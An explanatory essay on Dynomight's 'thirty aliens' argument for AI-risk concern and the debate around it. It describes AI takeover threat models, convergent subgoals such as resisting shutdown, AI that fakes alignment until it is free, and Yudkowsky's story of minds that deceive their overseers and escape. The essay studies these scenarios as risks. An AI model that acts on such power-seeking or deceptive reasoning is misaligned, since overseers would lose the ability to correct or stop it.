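# Dynomight's "Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments" and the simple case for worrying about AI

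## What the post argues

"Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments" is a blog post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight. It had reached the discussion site Hacker News by 2 October 2025. Dynomight argues that a person can reasonably worry about AI without a theory of how it will cause harm. They only need to imagine a few extremely clever aliens on their way to Earth, admit that this would be worrying, and recognize that equally clever AI may arrive within decades.

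In this debate, "AI risk" usually means the danger that AI systems more capable than any human will escape human control and kill or permanently disempower everybody. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by many senior researchers, that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about the danger for longer than almost anyone, goes further. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

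People usually reach conclusions like MIRI's through a chain of steps, most of which come with a technical term, and Dynomight objects to that chain. *meta on the simplest case for ai catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar complaint, listing insider jargon among the common faults of introductions to the subject. The subject was in the news when Dynomight wrote, and the bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had come out on 16 September 2025, about two weeks before the post reached Hacker News (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*). It is unclear whether the book prompted the post.

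### Thirty aliens

In Dynomight's thought experiment, a ship is heading for Earth with thirty aliens aboard, each with an IQ of 300. They breed at roughly the rate humans do, their technology is no better than ours, and no more ships are coming. To nemomarx, an early commenter on Hacker News, these restrictions seemed to spoil the scenario, since the author "goes out of their way to cut off" the frightening parts.

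Dynomight puts restrictions on the aliens so that a reader's worry will be about their intelligence. Most people who imagine an alien arrival imagine an invasion, which is frightening for reasons that have little to do with how clever the invaders are. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* lists many such reasons, including competition for scarce resources, forced human labour and the destruction of whole planets for energy or military exercises. If Dynomight's aliens could do any of that on arrival, a reader might agree that they were worrying without learning anything about intelligence.

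Holding the number to thirty rules out conquest by weight of numbers. Thirty beings cannot garrison a city, let alone a continent.

The limit on breeding keeps the aliens few for a long time. At growth of 2 percent a year, close to the fastest the world's human population has ever managed, thirty aliens become about 1,600 after two centuries, so they won't crowd humans out within a lifetime. AI differs here, because software is easy to copy and a company with one capable system can soon run a great many. Dynomight knew this and left it out. When a commenter on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, apparently proposed adding rapid reproduction to the story, Dynomight agreed that it would make the scenario more concerning, but expected some people to answer that AI needs enormous amounts of computing hardware, which nobody can produce overnight. Dynomight also thought self-improvement, the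 idea that an AI might redesign itself to become cleverer still, was plausible but that not everyone would accept it.

Because the aliens' technology is only equal to ours, they have no death rays, and the most obvious historical comparison, in which people with guns and ships meet people without them, doesn't apply. Whatever the aliens achieve on Earth, they must start with tools that humans already have.

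No more ships are coming in Dynomight's story, so the aliens have no reinforcements to wait for and no home government to report to. One commenter, Joker_vD, had assumed that thirty aliens in a single ship must be the advance party of a whole species, and found the story alarming for that reason.

That leaves a small group of newcomers whose only advantage is that they think far better than anyone on Earth. Dynomight argues that most people would still be concerned.

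### From aliens to AI

Set out in steps, the simple argument runs as follows.

1. If aliens with an IQ of 300 were about to arrive on Earth, that would be concerning.
2. AI with an IQ of 300 may arrive within the next few decades.
3. Nobody knows what AI with an IQ of 300 would be like.
4. So the possible arrival of such AI is concerning.

The premise about the aliens appeals to the reader's own reaction. Only someone who believes that if such aliens came to Earth, "that would definitely be fine" can reject it. The commenter ethan_heilman quoted that line on Lemmy and argued against it, saying that things would probably go well for the first two hundred years, with the risk growing as the alien population approached 100,000. (At 2 percent growth, the aliens would take about four hundred years to reach that number.) But Heilman conceded that it "wouldn't definitely be fine", which is enough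 to accept the premise.

Dynomight claims only that "it's entirely possible that AI with an IQ of 300 will arrive", as another reader, mikestew, quoted the post in the Hacker News thread. Dynomight gives no date or probability. Several people in the thread objected that present-day chatbots are nothing like a superintelligent alien. They may be right, but Dynomight's sentence is about the next few decades.

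The premise about ignorance connects the other two. Without it, a reader could accept that the aliens are worrying and that very intelligent AI is coming, and still deny that one has any bearing on the other. Human geniuses don't frighten us much, partly because we know a lot about them. They grew up among other people, need food and sleep, and mostly want the same sorts of things as their neighbours. We know none of this about the aliens, and Dynomight claims that we know none of it about an AI with an IQ of 300 either. A critic could therefore defeat the argument by naming a property that every such AI is sure to have and that is sure to make it safe. A property that such an AI would probably have, or that would probably make it safe, would only lower the level of concern.

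The commenter qsort put the structure in the notation of probability. Write *A* for the arrival of such an AI and *B* for a disaster that it causes. The chance of the disaster is then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the chance of disaster given that the AI arrives. The premise about arrival concerns P(A). The aliens, together with our ignorance, are there to persuade the reader that P(B | A) is too large to ignore. Dynomight puts a number on neither. Someone who thought each was 10 percent would get an overall risk of 1 percent, which is a long way from expecting doom and also a long way from nothing.

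### The argument Dynomight wants to replace

Dynomight offers the simple argument as a substitute for a more detailed one, which the post compresses into three steps. First, there will be a fast takeoff in AI abilities. Second, "Due to alignment difficulty and orthogonality, it will pursue dangerous convergent subgoals." Third, these subgoals will give the AI a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody can contain it and catastrophe follows. Someone new to the field would find this close to unreadable, which is partly the point, but each term has a fairly plain meaning.

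A *fast takeoff* is a jump from roughly human to far superhuman AI that happens too quickly for people to adjust. *Superintelligence FAQ* contrasts it with a slow scenario, which would give people decades to prepare that a fast takeoff would not. In the slow scenario, people in 2050 can already see that AI will match the average human in about twenty years. After it does, some humans remain smarter than the machines for another fifty years, and they use the time to test and retest them and build institutions for living with them. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* lists fast takeoff as its first claim, predicting that AI capable of real scientific work would outperform human intelligence "immediately (or very quickly)". Sceptics understand the step in much the same way. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk against the whole line of thought, calls it a runaway reaction and compares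 it with the question physicists had to settle in 1945 of whether an atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere.

*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. *Domination* describes it as ensuring that AI acts "in conformity with human goals". *Alignment difficulty* is the claim that alignment is hard enough for developers to get it wrong.

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" here means independent. If the thesis is true, nobody can count on a system to become kind or sensible just because it is very intelligent.

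*Convergent subgoals* are aims that help with almost any final goal. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess both do better with more computing power, and both fail if someone switches them off. So systems with different final goals may all come to protect themselves and gather resources, even though no one asked them to.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in power large enough to let its holder control the world's future.

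The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, shows how these ideas combine. Someone asks an AI to make paperclips and sets no limits. *Domination* retells the story with the AI consuming all the material on the planet, without evil intent at any stage. The owners wanted a reasonable number of paperclips but didn't convey that, which is a failure of alignment. The AI is brilliant but still pursues paperclips, as the orthogonality thesis allows. Raw material helps it make them, as it would help with most goals, and so does staying switched on. By the time people object, the AI is too powerful for them to stop.

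Dynomight's three steps are a fair summary of this familiar version, but some people who argue at length about AI risk do not rely on a fast takeoff. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* includes a route on which superhuman AI "would gradually come to control the future", because its greater intelligence lets it gain power and resources more easily than humans can. That route requires no sudden jump, and perhaps no single moment when anyone gains a decisive advantage. A person could therefore reject the first of Dynomight's three steps and still hold a different detailed argument.

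The simple argument doesn't depend on any of these technical claims. Someone who expects a slow takeoff, or who thinks alignment will be manageable, can still agree that an AI with an IQ of 300 is worrying. Only someone *certain* that alignment will succeed has to disagree, because they claim to know what such an AI would be like.

### What "an IQ of 300" can mean

Psychologists scale IQ scores so that the population has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. An IQ is therefore a statement about rank. Someone with a score of 115 is one deviation above the mean and ahead of about 84 percent of people, and someone with 130 is ahead of about 98 percent. A score of 300 would lie

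(300 − 100) / 15 ≈ 13.3

deviations above the mean. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in 10^40 does that well. Only some eight billion people are alive. The top place among them falls about 6.4 deviations above the mean, at an IQ near 196.

LegionMammal978 made this complaint on Hacker News, gave the same ceiling of about 196, and wished that people would find better terminology. The commenter added that reported scores above 200 come from tests that behave strangely at the extremes. This is correct, and it means that no being could have an IQ of 300 in the sense that a person has an IQ of 120. Another commenter, catapart, found it funny that an essay against over-complication would open "the can of worms" of IQ.

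NoahZuniga replied to catapart that nobody should take the IQ of 300 literally. Dynomight is "just using that as a simple way" to convey that these beings are very smart, and anyone who dislikes the number can read "2x as smart as the smartest human" instead. That substitute is flawed too, because IQ ranks people and has no unit to double. But the reply is right that the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. The premises would work as well with 250, 1,000, or "far smarter than anyone who has ever lived", though the last is less vivid.

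Dynomight means more than a high IQ. In a passage that Ajedi32 copied into the thread on frontpage, Dynomight describes AI "with an IQ of 300 and all human capabilities". Ajedi32 also quoted, apparently from the post, a description of something that "wants things and does stuff", forms relationships and plans far ahead. A program that excelled at intelligence tests but could do nothing else would not qualify, nor would a system that answered any question but never pursued goals of its own.

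This second half of the definition matters more than the arithmetic. Whether advanced AI will have goals is disputed, and AI Impacts treats it as a step that needs its own defence. Dynomight includes the goals in the description of what may arrive. This is partly why the simple argument is shorter, and a reader who accepts the premise about arrival has also accepted that the AI will have goals as well as high test scores.

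### What the conclusion covers

Heilman's main objection on Lemmy was that Dynomight's framing of the question is too black and white. Everything carries some risk, so saying that AI does too adds very little. Heilman wanted to know how large the risk is, over what period, what it would cost to reduce it and how it compares with other dangers. Heilman gave the example of breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. They could help nuclear weapons spread, but they could also supply a great deal of energy without warming the climate, so a government can't decide whether to build one just by knowing that the danger is real.

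The argument concludes only that concern about such AI is warranted. It does not show that catastrophe is likely, or that AI is more dangerous than climate change or a pandemic, and it does not establish the need for any law, pause or research programme. Dynomight agreed in a reply that the argument is "fine as an intellectual exercise", but that anyone who wants to use it to support a particular policy must first weigh the risks against the rewards. In the same reply, Dynomight calls the risk "quite large" and thinks it justifies spending significant resources, though Dynomight is somewhat unsure how to spend them well. Dynomight adds that the minimal argument definitely does not imply that the risk is this large or that the spending is justified.

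## Why prefer a short argument to a detailed one

A short argument is attractive mainly because Dynomight's conclusion is modest and needs less support than a prediction of catastrophe would. Each extra premise an argument depends on makes it less likely that all of them are true, and gives sceptics another one to dispute.

### What extra premises cost

Suppose a detailed argument has five premises, and a reader thinks each has an 80 percent chance of being true. (These are invented numbers, as are the others in this example.) If the premises are independent, so that learning that one is true tells the reader nothing about the rest, the chance that all five are true is

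0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A reader who finds each of five independent premises 80 percent likely should give only about a one-in-three chance that all five are true. With ten such premises, the chance falls to about 11 percent.

Length alone does not make an argument weak. Five independent premises at 99 percent each have a 95 percent chance of all being true, while two at 50 percent have only a 25 percent chance. The chance also depends heavily on whether the premises are independent. Someone who learns that AI systems pursue goals stubbornly should become more confident that they will resist being switched off, so these two premises tend to be true or false together. For five premises at 80 percent each, the chance that all are true would be 80 percent if they were always true or false together, and zero if no two could be false at once.

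A sceptic can misuse this arithmetic, because the 33 percent describes only one route to disaster. Write *S* for the case where all five premises are true and *D* for a disaster. Then

P(D) = P(S) × P(D | S) + P(not S) × P(D | not S).

Suppose disaster is certain if all the premises hold and has a 10 percent chance if at least one fails. The total risk is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.10, or about 40 percent. If the sceptic then refutes one premise, P(S) drops to zero, but the total risk only drops to 10 percent.

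Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that people make this mistake in practice about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Many, he argues, wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find it implausible that an AI will "go rogue". He worries more about the power ASI will confer and about its making dangerous technologies easier to create, which could end in disaster even if no AI ever escaped anyone's control. Some refutations would still rule out nearly every route to disaster, such as a proof that machines can never outthink people, which would answer both Nielsen and Dynomight.

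### Which details Dynomight left out

Dynomight gave a similar reason on Lemmy for leaving rapid copying and self-improvement out of the alien story. Copying, Dynomight worried, would increase the "surface area of disagreement". With self-improvement, someone could object that an AI might reach an IQ of 300 only after a long process of redesigning itself. By then, physical limits might prevent it from getting much better without new hardware, which it might need humans to provide. Dynomight said, a little tentatively, that the goal was to find the scenario that needs the fewest assumptions and is hardest to dispute, even if it isn't the most likely.

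This is a sensible way to argue with someone who already finds the thirty aliens worrying. If a small group that breeds slowly is a concern, then AI that can copy itself should be at least as much of one, and readers don't have to accept that AI can copy itself to follow the argument. But the restriction also makes the story less forceful. It didn't frighten nemomarx, for instance. Copying may be the main reason for such a reader to worry about AI, and a version without it avoids a dispute about copying but doesn't persuade them.

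### What the longer argument explains

Katja Grace set out the detailed argument in her August 2022 essay for AI Impacts to look for holes in it. Her outline has three parts.

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. Such systems are economically valuable, training may produce them by accident, and a system with some goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently.
2. Their goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human goals or how to give an AI any particular goal reliably. Harmful goals can also look useful at first: an AI that cares only about a company's revenue might serve the company well until it has enough influence to raise revenue in ways that blatantly harm society.
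3. Systems like these, in the numbers likely to exist, could take control of the future from humans, either rapidly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

The argument needs all three parts to be true, so their probabilities multiply. Within each part, however, many of the reasons are alternatives, so refuting one doesn't refute the others. If any one of three independent reasons would be enough to establish a premise, and each has a 50 percent chance of being right, the premise has a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of every claim in a detailed argument therefore makes the argument look weaker than it is.

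The detailed argument also explains why we should expect harm, which Dynomight's premise about ignorance can't do. If nobody knows what an AI would want, it might want something harmless. MIRI, which reposted *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, agrees that guessing an AI's final goal in advance looks hopeless. Nobody watching evolution would have predicted creatures who enjoy slapstick comedy. But MIRI thinks we can still predict an AI's convergent subgoals, which are useful for almost any final goal.

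MIRI's main illustration is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, and it doesn't need to hate anyone to do so. An AI acting in the wider world would take energy and raw materials for the same reason, including those people need to survive. It would also have a reason to remove humans as rivals, since they could build a second AI with different goals. Even an AI too powerful to care about rivals might make the planet uninhabitable with the heat and waste from its industry. For these reasons, MIRI rejects the idea that ignorance makes good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win doesn't give it an even chance of winning.

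This depends on the AI having the wrong goals, and MIRI describes how that would happen. Developers train a modern AI until it behaves well in the situations they test, rather than writing goals into it, so it may end up pursuing something that merely coincided with good behaviour in training. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who ate well and left us with a taste for sugar and fat that was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

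MIRI distinguishes between *outer alignment*, which means choosing the right goal for an AI, and *inner alignment*, which means getting the chosen goal into the AI. It considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. If that is right, developers would have no way to use even a perfect description of human values. Because MIRI doubts that anyone will solve the problem in time, it wants governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI development. Governments would track the relevant hardware and confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could halt it if necessary. The argument about thirty aliens does not provide a reason to track hardware.

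A detailed argument can also be checked against evidence one step at a time. For each gap Grace finds, she describes what the world might look like if the gap mattered. In one of these worlds, customers mostly want systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything. That world already looked unlikely by February 2026. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, 2026) pointed to AI that carries out programming projects by itself and to the strong economic and military incentives to go further. It is harder to rule out another of Grace's worlds, in which AI systems make strategic plans to keep Walmart profitable but act like someone doing a job and show no desire to control everything else.

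### Whether the missing premises are really gone

Dynomight's argument has fewer steps, but it may not rest on proportionately fewer assumptions. A reader who worries about the aliens presumably thinks that they may want things that are bad for us, that their great intelligence would help them get those things, and that we might be unable to stop them. These assumptions closely resemble the claims Dynomight set out to avoid.

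Dynomight's argument relies on weaker versions of some of the detailed argument's assumptions, which is a real advantage. It assumes only that, for all anyone knows, AI *might* pursue dangerous subgoals, whereas the detailed argument assumes that it *will*.

The short argument still relies on other assumptions, but they are harder to see. One is that such AI will have goals, which Dynomight includes in the definition. Grace questions this by imagining a machine that runs on an enormous number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever its body is in the hallway. It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do so, let alone seeking power. The reader's reaction to the aliens also relies on the assumption that intelligence brings power.

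The simple argument's hidden premises become clear when somebody isn't worried by it. Ethan Heilman accepted on Lemmy that the aliens wouldn't definitely be fine, but expected them to help with more immediate risks at first. Heilman thought that over two hundred years humans would probably modify themselves and the aliens until the two were about equally capable. To persuade Heilman that the danger is more serious than that, Dynomight would need a detailed argument about what the aliens might want and how they could get it before humans caught up.

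A short argument can still depend on an analogy. Veedrac, in *Veedrac's Shortform*, recommends keeping track of which short arguments would still hold if their analogies failed, because analogies are hard to get right. Dynomight's argument, in its present form, would not hold without its analogy. MIRI also lists overreliance on analogies among the common errors in thinking about AI, though it often uses comparisons to chess programs, tigers and horses.

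### Possible doom and likely doom

A few months before Dynomight's post, LessWrong users had much the same dispute under David Gross's *AI Doomerism in 1879* (2025). Gross had found a chapter by the novelist George Eliot in which a character fears that machines will replace humanity. Matthew Barnett, a sceptic about AI doom, commented that if people could foresee the danger in 1879, the case for doom can't really rest on technical facts about modern AI. Another commenter agreed. They found the simple thought that "building minds vastly smarter than our own seems dangerous" compelling by itself, and considered the details of current AI systems about as relevant to it as beetle neurons are to whether a modern government will care about us.

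In reply, Barnett did not dispute that advanced AI could be dangerous. He thought that this claim needs little evidence, much like the claim that extraterrestrials or large-scale human cloning might be dangerous. But he argued that the claim that doom is *likely*, by which he meant more likely than not, "demands much stronger evidence". He suspected his opponents of a motte-and-bailey, in which someone asserts a bold claim, retreats to a safer one under criticism, and later carries on as if they had defended the bold one.

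Barnett is right about the gap, and Dynomight's argument is on the modest side of it. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively. Accepting the premise about the aliens does nothing to establish that number. MIRI's argument has four factual steps: AI will not stop at human ability, it will pursue goals, they will be the wrong goals, and this will be lethal. If the steps were independent and formed the only route to extinction, each would need a probability of about 97 percent to give 90 percent overall. MIRI would probably deny that they are independent, since it thinks the persistence that makes an AI useful for long tasks also makes it resist interference. But even if the steps were all true or all false together, each would need a probability of at least 90 percent.

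The modest claim covers a wide range of probabilities, however, and Dynomight's argument doesn't show where in that range the risk falls. One participant in *AI Doomerism in 1879* thought that arguments available in the nineteenth century could reasonably take someone above a 5 percent chance of doom, though not above 50, and that technical evidence could then move the estimate in either direction. A 5 percent chance of losing everything is well short of "likely", but few people would call it a bare possibility.

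Readers demand more steps in an argument when its conclusion is bolder. Critics in the comments on MIRI's essay complained that it was missing some important ones. Their main example was a period of several years in which AI is about as good as people at programming and research but not yet far better. One critic thought that three years of this would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. In another comment, the writer said they would have been less critical if MIRI had argued only that AI seems extremely dangerous and that our survival is uncertain.

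A defender of the essay answered by comparing AI to a dragon raised in a city. If the dragon grows slowly, the city gets plenty of practice while it is small, but the lessons must still work the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. A critic agreed that the two situations differ but denied that the lessons would therefore *probably* fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To support its confidence, MIRI must show that the lessons would probably fail, whereas Dynomight needs only a real chance of failure to justify concern.

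### Other short cases

Short versions of the argument existed before Dynomight's. The character in Eliot's chapter argues that machines which need less and less tending may eventually repair and reproduce themselves, after which natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". This argument doesn't require the machines to be conscious or hostile, but it does require them to multiply, an assumption Dynomight chose not to make.

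Alan Turing made a similar prediction in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He thought that once machines could think, they would soon surpass us, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage. Turing assumed that greater ability would lead to control and did not discuss what the machines would want. He also went further than Dynomight by expecting a takeover rather than only worrying about one.

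The computer scientist Stuart Russell came closest to Dynomight's story of thirty aliens. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, a superior alien civilization emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office message. The joke illustrates complacency well. But a superior civilization presumably has superior technology, so readers may fear it for reasons that Dynomight's story excludes.

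Richard Ngo's "second species" argument, from *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), starts with the observation that humans control the planet because of their intelligence. If we build agents much more intelligent than ourselves and they don't want to obey us, we may become only the second most powerful species. Ngo thought this short version relied on vague concepts, so to defend it he expanded it into four claims, about superhuman intelligence, large-scale goals, conflict with human goals and eventual control.

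Linch's *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, written about four months after Dynomight's post, also came out longer and more detailed than a simplest case perhaps should be, as Linch admits. Its four-step argument assumes that companies will build AI better than humans at almost all important tasks, that many such systems will seek goals, and that nobody can specify or verify what they will want. The last two assumptions overlap with much of the first two parts of Grace's outline. In the fourth step, Linch says only that this "can all end very badly", but by the end of the piece he describes humans not getting what they want as the default outcome, which is a claim about likelihood.

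Some short arguments don't assume that AI will have goals. In *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, Lovre argues that AI is likely to change life more in a short time than anything has since our species began, and that the result could be very bad for people because rapid change is hard to steer when powerful parties want different things. The conclusion is as modest as Dynomight's, but the premise about change is a much stronger claim than that very intelligent AI may arrive within decades. In *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*, the blog frommatter treats nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change as products of intelligence, and expects AI to bring more such dangers sooner. This assumes that AI won't help defenders more than attackers, and frommatter concedes that it might. A reader who doubts that AI will ever want anything could accept either argument and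 still reject Dynomight's.

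## Is superhuman AI like a shipload of clever aliens?

Dynomight's argument rests on an analogy, so a critic can either deny that thirty very clever aliens would be worrying or point to a difference that makes AI safer than the aliens. Readers on Hacker News raised objections of both kinds almost immediately, and other writers have made stronger versions of most of them.

### Clever people are often not powerful

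The commenter dinobones wrote in the thread on Frontpage that an IQ of 300 "in a vacuum gets you nothing", because changing the world takes status, power or influence. The commenter added that plenty of highly intelligent people launch startups, and most of them can't even sell a $20-a-month subscription.

Katja Grace gives this objection more support in her essay for AI Impacts. She thinks humans are powerful largely because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can easily get drinks from across the oceans. Even among people who share the same technology, intelligence doesn't seem to give an overwhelming advantage. Grace cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also notes that the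 Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the legendarily clever John von Neumann. On this view, thirty aliens would do superb research, but the eight billion humans would still own nearly everything.

ACCount37, who defended the comparison most persistently in the thread, imagined how the aliens might get around this. Ten years after landing, they could be running the computer company Dell and designing chips that its rivals can't match, or they could have gone into politics instead. Another commenter, alwa, expected someone rich to find the aliens useful and start cloning them on an industrial scale.

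Unlike the Stone Age genius, the aliens in these stories start with all of human technology. An AI probably would too, and Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating. But the aliens at Dell can presumably own shares and keep their profits, while the income from an AI's work would probably go to its owner. Grace considers this a severe disadvantage for an AI trying to gain power.

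Differences between people may also be a poor guide to what a much larger difference would do. In a discussion at The Argument, an online magazine, a commenter said that humans are often close enough in intelligence for other factors to dominate. Grace had considered this reply and doubted it. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale. Under the standard Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score at that gap is

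1 / (1 + 10^(2000/400)) ≈ 0.00001,

or about one win in 100,000 games. So the human range is wide, as Grace says. But her example also illustrates how completely a wide gap can settle a contest that depends only on thinking. Business and politics depend on money, allies and luck as well, and we don't know how far a very large gap in intelligence would make up for lacking them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also wrote a short story in which thinking speed makes up for nearly every disadvantage. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) puts humanity in the position of the AI. The average IQ on its Earth is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker at one bit a second, and after about six weeks people have received a single grid of data, something like one frame of a video. The next frame arrives ten years later. Physicists use the time between frames to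 work out the laws of the senders' universe, and eventually conclude that our own is a simulation on the senders' computer. The senders turn out to be rather dim. Humans pretend to be stupid too, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and pay a gullible stranger to mix some vials that come in the mail. The vials produce microscopic machines that let the humans act in the senders' world. All this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the senders, who never suspect anything.

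That is a speed advantage of about sixty billion to one, and Yudkowsky's humans also have a whole civilization. Dynomight's thirty aliens have neither advantage, so the story gives little reason to fear them. It does give some reason to think that AI could be worse than the aliens if it ran much faster than a brain and in many copies. But the story is fiction, and the persuasion and chemistry in it work because Yudkowsky decided they would.

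Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doubts that intelligence could grow into such power. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and defended his views in writing. He objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

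Alexander (2026) answered on 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word. He cited studies that found a general factor of cognitive ability in other animals, including rats and primates. He added that the AI models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. This is good evidence that "an IQ of 300" could describe a general ability, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments. Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story learn a great deal by reading about the senders' experiments, and they need someone else to mix the vials.

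### Switching it off

The commenter charcircuit argued that the comparison fails because people can easily terminate a computer program. Gyges (2026) argues in more detail in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that today's AI needs a lot of electricity, hardware and maintenance from humans, nearly around the clock, so people who are unhappy with an AI can just unplug it. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own power, spare parts and warehouse with armed guards, but thinks we are nowhere close to that.

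But a government could also arrest or kill the thirty aliens on the day they landed, since their technology is no better than ours. A reader who still finds them worrying presumably thinks that nobody would act in time, because the aliens would seem friendly or useful. An off switch is therefore less of a difference between AI and the aliens than it first appears. In either case, people would have to recognize that they needed to act and be willing to accept the losses from doing so.

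Shutting off an AI could do great harm. Another commenter, pixl97, argued that people are already building AI into infrastructure and military systems, and that anyone who shuts off an AI that the electricity supply depends on must decide how much of the economy, and how many people, to sacrifice. AlexandrB pointed out that AI depends on us too, since it needs chip factories, power stations and intercontinental internet links, and a world war would destroy it within months. pixl97 replied that nine-tenths of humanity would probably be dead in that case as well. An AI might never need to guard its own warehouse if enough people's lives depended on keeping it running.

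ACCount37 gave GPT-4o as an example of a failed shutdown. By this account, OpenAI shut the model down and then had to bring it back because so many users defended it, even though it was far from superintelligent and wasn't aiming for that result. Dinobones answered with the online game World of Warcraft. Its original version disappeared in 2006, and players got the company to bring it back in 2019, but nobody thinks the game was scheming. This is a fair reply, and GPT-4o's return isn't evidence of an AI seeking power. But the game also shows that a product can gain loyal defenders without any intelligence, and a system that deliberately tried to win them might do better.

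Gyges's remedy for AI that causes trouble is to make people monitor it, as they do with airlines and power plants. Gyges argues that companies mostly began monitoring their systems after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that nothing as big has happened since.

Supervision can fail too, as Gyges's own account illustrates. Gyges says that so-called rogue AI is just AI that its operators neglected to shut down or watch, even though it cost millions of dollars to run. People won't use an off switch if they don't notice that they need it, and these lapses happened with systems that were far from superhuman. A much cleverer AI might also try to look harmless, as the humans in Yudkowsky's story do.

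### Who gives the orders

Some commenters thought Dynomight's aliens were the wrong comparison because they have goals of their own. Spivak preferred robots with an IQ of 300 that obey their makers without question, and concluded that the humans in control are the real risk. BeetleB wanted the aliens to be under the command of a government or an armed group. Gyges also considers AI companies more dangerous than AI, because governments are important customers, AI makes mass surveillance cheap, and some companies, in Gyges's view, talk about an arms race with China that they stand to profit from.

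In reply to Spivak, pixl97 distinguished misuse from loss of control. In misuse, an obedient AI does what a villain wants. Dynomight is worried about an AI with its own motives, which may only pretend to obey its owners. Reducing one danger can make the other worse, since an AI that always obeyed would have no dangerous aims of its own but would make a better weapon.

The objection is stronger if we can expect AI to obey us. Gyges does, arguing that getting AI to follow instructions was supposed to be hard and mostly isn't any more. The systems that broke into important things had been told to hack and merely hacked the wrong targets, which Gyges calls a reasonable mistake. As AI gets smarter, it also gets better at working out what people really want. If we could be sure this would continue up to an IQ of 300, the comparison with aliens would fail, because we would know the most important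 thing about such an AI before it arrived. But a system that breaks into the wrong target, even by a reasonable mistake, is a reason not to be sure. An AI could also understand what people want without caring about it, as con artists do.

Grace suggests comparing AI with corporations instead. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any individual's ability, and nobody knows how to give one exactly the right goals. They cause real problems, yet few people expect them to exterminate us. Someone might answer that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them, or that they aren't smart or consistent enough to be so deadly. Grace accepts that such differences may exist, but she thinks an argument for AI doom has to include them. Dynomight's argument does include one, because it is about beings with an IQ of 300, and no corporation thinks like that.

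### Aliens in fiction and AI raised on human writing

Another complaint came from breppp, who said that people associate alien invasions with mass slaughter, and that Dynomight transfers this fear to something unrelated. ACCount37 replied that aliens might be benign, and asked whether breppp would stake all of humanity on that "might". Breppp said yes, but thought the question was beside the point because humans make AI and did not make the aliens.

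Many people would probably worry less if the aliens were replaced with thirty human children, born next year, who would grow up to have an IQ of 300. Some of that difference may come from science fiction about aliens, but some of it is reasonable, because we know far more about human children than about aliens. So the comparison depends partly on whether AI would be as strange to us as the aliens.

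Superhuman AI might not be like a shipload of aliens, because companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing. Even ACCount37 thought that this training pushes them towards something shaped like a human mind, with failures that are "amusingly humanlike".

Grace makes a similar argument about values. Yudkowsky had worried that an AI might learn nearly all human values but miss an essential one, such as our dislike of boredom, and then repeat a single perfect moment forever. Grace thinks people make this kind of mistake when they write down values from memory, like a child who draws a face and forgets the nose. AI that has learned from many photographs of faces almost never forgets the nose. If it learned her values as well as it has learned faces, Grace finds it plausible that it would carry them out better than she does. Humans also differ in what they value, so a small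 error needn't be a disaster. But she makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its trainers want until it is free to pursue others, a problem we haven't had to deal with in image generators.

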